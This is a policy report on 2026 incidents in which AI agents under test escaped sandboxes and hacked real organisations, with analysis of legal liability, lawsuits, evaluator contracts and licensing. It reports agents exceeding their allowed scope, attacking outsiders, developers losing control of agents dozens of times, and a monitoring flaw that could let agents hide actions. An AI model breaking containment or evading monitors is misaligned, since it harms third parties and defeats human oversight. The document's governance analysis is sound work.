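In the 2026 incidents, models entered computers whose owners had never agreed to a test. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The CFAA applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and the British law requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorised. Staff who set a model to attack a fictional company did not intend it to attack a real one. The model isn't a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it instead. *Ninth Circuit* (Techdirt, 2026) describes a ruling by an American appeals court that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, although the person using it might.

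In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI, and compared the attack to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm as an experiment in 1988, and it spread across the early internet. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access the computers, not that he meant to damage them. A case against OpenAI would be harder to prove, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents in a sandbox.

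*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a CFAA clause on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. However, the clause also requires intentional access to a computer, which prosecutors would still have to prove. British law leaves a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

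A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim doesn't have to prove intent. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer was careful, but this rule does not extend to AI agents. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless. To do so, it would need to establish what reasonable care means in a new field, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

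Weil, a law professor, would prefer a rule like the one for people who keep wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals do even if they were careful. Victims would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care, but useful safety tests would cost more, even at careful laboratories.

Later victims may find negligence easier to prove. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told AFP that it shouldn't be hard to show that companies could have anticipated such attacks now that they have begun (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The agents at UK AISI began going outside their scope on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for attacking Hugging Face. AISI would therefore have found it harder than OpenAI to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But AISI has found no resulting harm, so it is unclear who could sue.

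### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action at that time, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about safety. These claims depend little on whether anyone intended the break-in.

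IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks on outsiders were confirmed. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named OpenAI organisations. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as a violation, they would total about $3.5 million. Court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing, or the loss of any profits from the alleged misconduct, could matter much more than these penalties.

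OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers' models also broke into real organisations, and Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. But only OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox to do so. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

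In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incidents, according to METR's *Updates*. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to companies that operate AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to rely on existing hacking law, use the Federal Trade Commission's rules or write a new law.

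In Britain, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it found its incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. No British prosecution or lawsuit over it appears to be public.

### What a contract should settle

A contract between a developer and a laboratory can't remove a victim's right to sue either of them, but it can assign each job to someone specific and so prevent the kind of misunderstanding that left Irregular's environments open. The table lists terms that would address the failures of 2026.

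| Question | What the contract could require | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the environment? | The laboratory checks the seal before each evaluation, and the developer confirms the result | Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the internet connection |
| Who watches? | A named team monitors each run and can stop it without asking permission | Nobody was monitoring AISI's July test itself |
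| Whom must the laboratory tell? | Affected outsiders, and every client whose tests used the faulty setup | One laboratory's tests affected four developers |
| How long must it keep records? | At least a year, in secure storage | One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months |
| Can clients have old runs rechecked? | The laboratory identifies every run that used the faulty setup | Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs |
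| Who pays for harm? | The two parties agree how to split the cost and who buys insurance | The law gives no clear answer |

Many contracts require a laboratory to notify a client only if something goes wrong in that client's own test. The commentary in SC Media recommends that laboratories also report faults in shared equipment, even if they find them during another client's test. The "receipt" it proposes for every run would also show whether clients shared systems, so the laboratory could tell one client about a fault without revealing what another was testing.

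Keeping records is risky, since transcripts may contain hazardous answers or developers' secrets. But a laboratory that deleted everything after six months would have lost the evidence of the January incident before Anthropic found it in August. One solution is to keep configuration records for years and delete the most dangerous transcripts sooner, once someone has checked them for incidents.

The contract should also cover changes to the test. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Models tested before the change may have had tools or information that later ones lacked. Unless the laboratory reports the change, a client could mistake the effect of losing internet access for a difference in hacking ability.

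### Who pays the laboratories?

A laboratory's funding can affect which questions it asks and how bluntly it reports the answers.

| Main source of money | Example | Advantage | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Irregular, which also has private investors | The companies creating the risk pay for the tests | A client may go elsewhere after an unwelcome result |
| Government | UK AISI | The laboratory has no customers to please | Ministers may also want investment from the companies it tests |
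| Philanthropy | METR | The laboratory can study subjects that no client would pay for | Donors have their own priorities |

METR has raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of leading developers make or direct. But it acknowledges that it uses large amounts of free computing from developers. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that this help and its access to private models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

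UK AISI helps fund METR and has said it intends to have METR review AISI's July incident. Government funding doesn't prove that METR would be lenient with AISI, and few other organisations have the skills to do the review. But the review should disclose the funding, just as it would if the money had come from a developer.

Commercial relationships can create stronger conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will work inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract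 work for OpenAI.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The standard is sensible, but no outside laboratory can fully meet it while developers control access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A common fund could pay for testing and computing, and an independent body, rather than the developers, could choose the laboratories. Access would still depend on the developers' cooperation unless the law required it.

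### What evaluators can see and publish

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account. On 15 October, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of these arrangements.

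| Arrangement | Access | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
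| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves the staff beforehand | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment evaluations | OpenAI approves the staff beforehand | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

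METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. METR also keeps the team's work from colleagues working on other projects with Anthropic. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it means the team can't ask all of METR's experts for help.

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request delays to its assessors' publications. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If an employee revealed that a monitor had failed, for example, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn about the failure.

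OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the magazine's main criticism.

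The November terms improve in one respect on those of an earlier pilot. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks that summer looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

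METR's terms at Anthropic are much stronger than anything OpenAI has announced, but Anthropic does not offer them to every laboratory. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. Withholding hazardous biological details may be justified, but Anthropic could require SecureBio to redact only those details without controlling the whole report.

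Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison isn't perfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation became more pressing in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

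### Government access and compulsory audits

Government testing of AI models also depends largely on developers agreeing to it. Under a voluntary American framework, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Keeping a newly discovered attack secret makes sense, but the government could publish what it tests for, how long the tests take and what happens after a bad result. Without these facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the testing is adequate.

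The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds, because a developer that refused a test would have to consider what else the government might do. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A Lawfare article describes a colleague's argument that export controls already work as an unofficial off switch, with serious due process problems.

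The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, commits the companies to independent evaluation but does not specify how that evaluation should work. Europe's code of practice for developers calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the word, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

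Illinois has gone further with its law SB 315. From 1 January 2028, it will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits check compliance with the required rules, so an auditor could pass a developer without testing how well its model can hack. Developers will also hire their own auditors, so the law doesn't remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

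### Should laboratories need a licence?

No general licence exists for laboratories that test AI for dangerous abilities. The best argument for one is that the people at risk have no say in the contract. Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's sandbox, and the companies that Claude attacked had never heard of Irregular's test. For much the same reason, governments already make laboratories register before they keep certain pathogens. A licence for AI testing could require a sealed environment, live monitoring, insurance and prompt reports of incidents. It could also bar a laboratory from testing after a serious failure until an inspector approved the repairs.

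Good licensing rules would be hard to write at present. The published containment measures are only months old, and detailed rules could lock in today's mistakes. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan tests models before release, told Semafor that even a tester who follows every best practice may need new ones. Small biological laboratories could struggle to pay for inspections, leaving developers with fewer organisations to choose from. A government could also threaten to withdraw the licence of a laboratory that criticised its policies or a company it favoured.

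Licensing only external laboratories would also miss much of the problem. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and AISI is part of the British government, so such a licence would have covered only the incidents at Irregular.

Licensing dangerous activities would make more sense than licensing types of organisation. Anyone who ran a highly capable model with reduced cyber safeguards would need a licence, whether they worked for a developer, another company or a government, but researchers who put ordinary biology questions to a public model would not. The licence should cover containment but not what a laboratory publishes, so that officials couldn't use it to suppress an unwelcome result. In Britain, AISI could not credibly inspect itself. The Health and Safety Executive already inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and could do the job if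 it hired people who understood cyber ranges.
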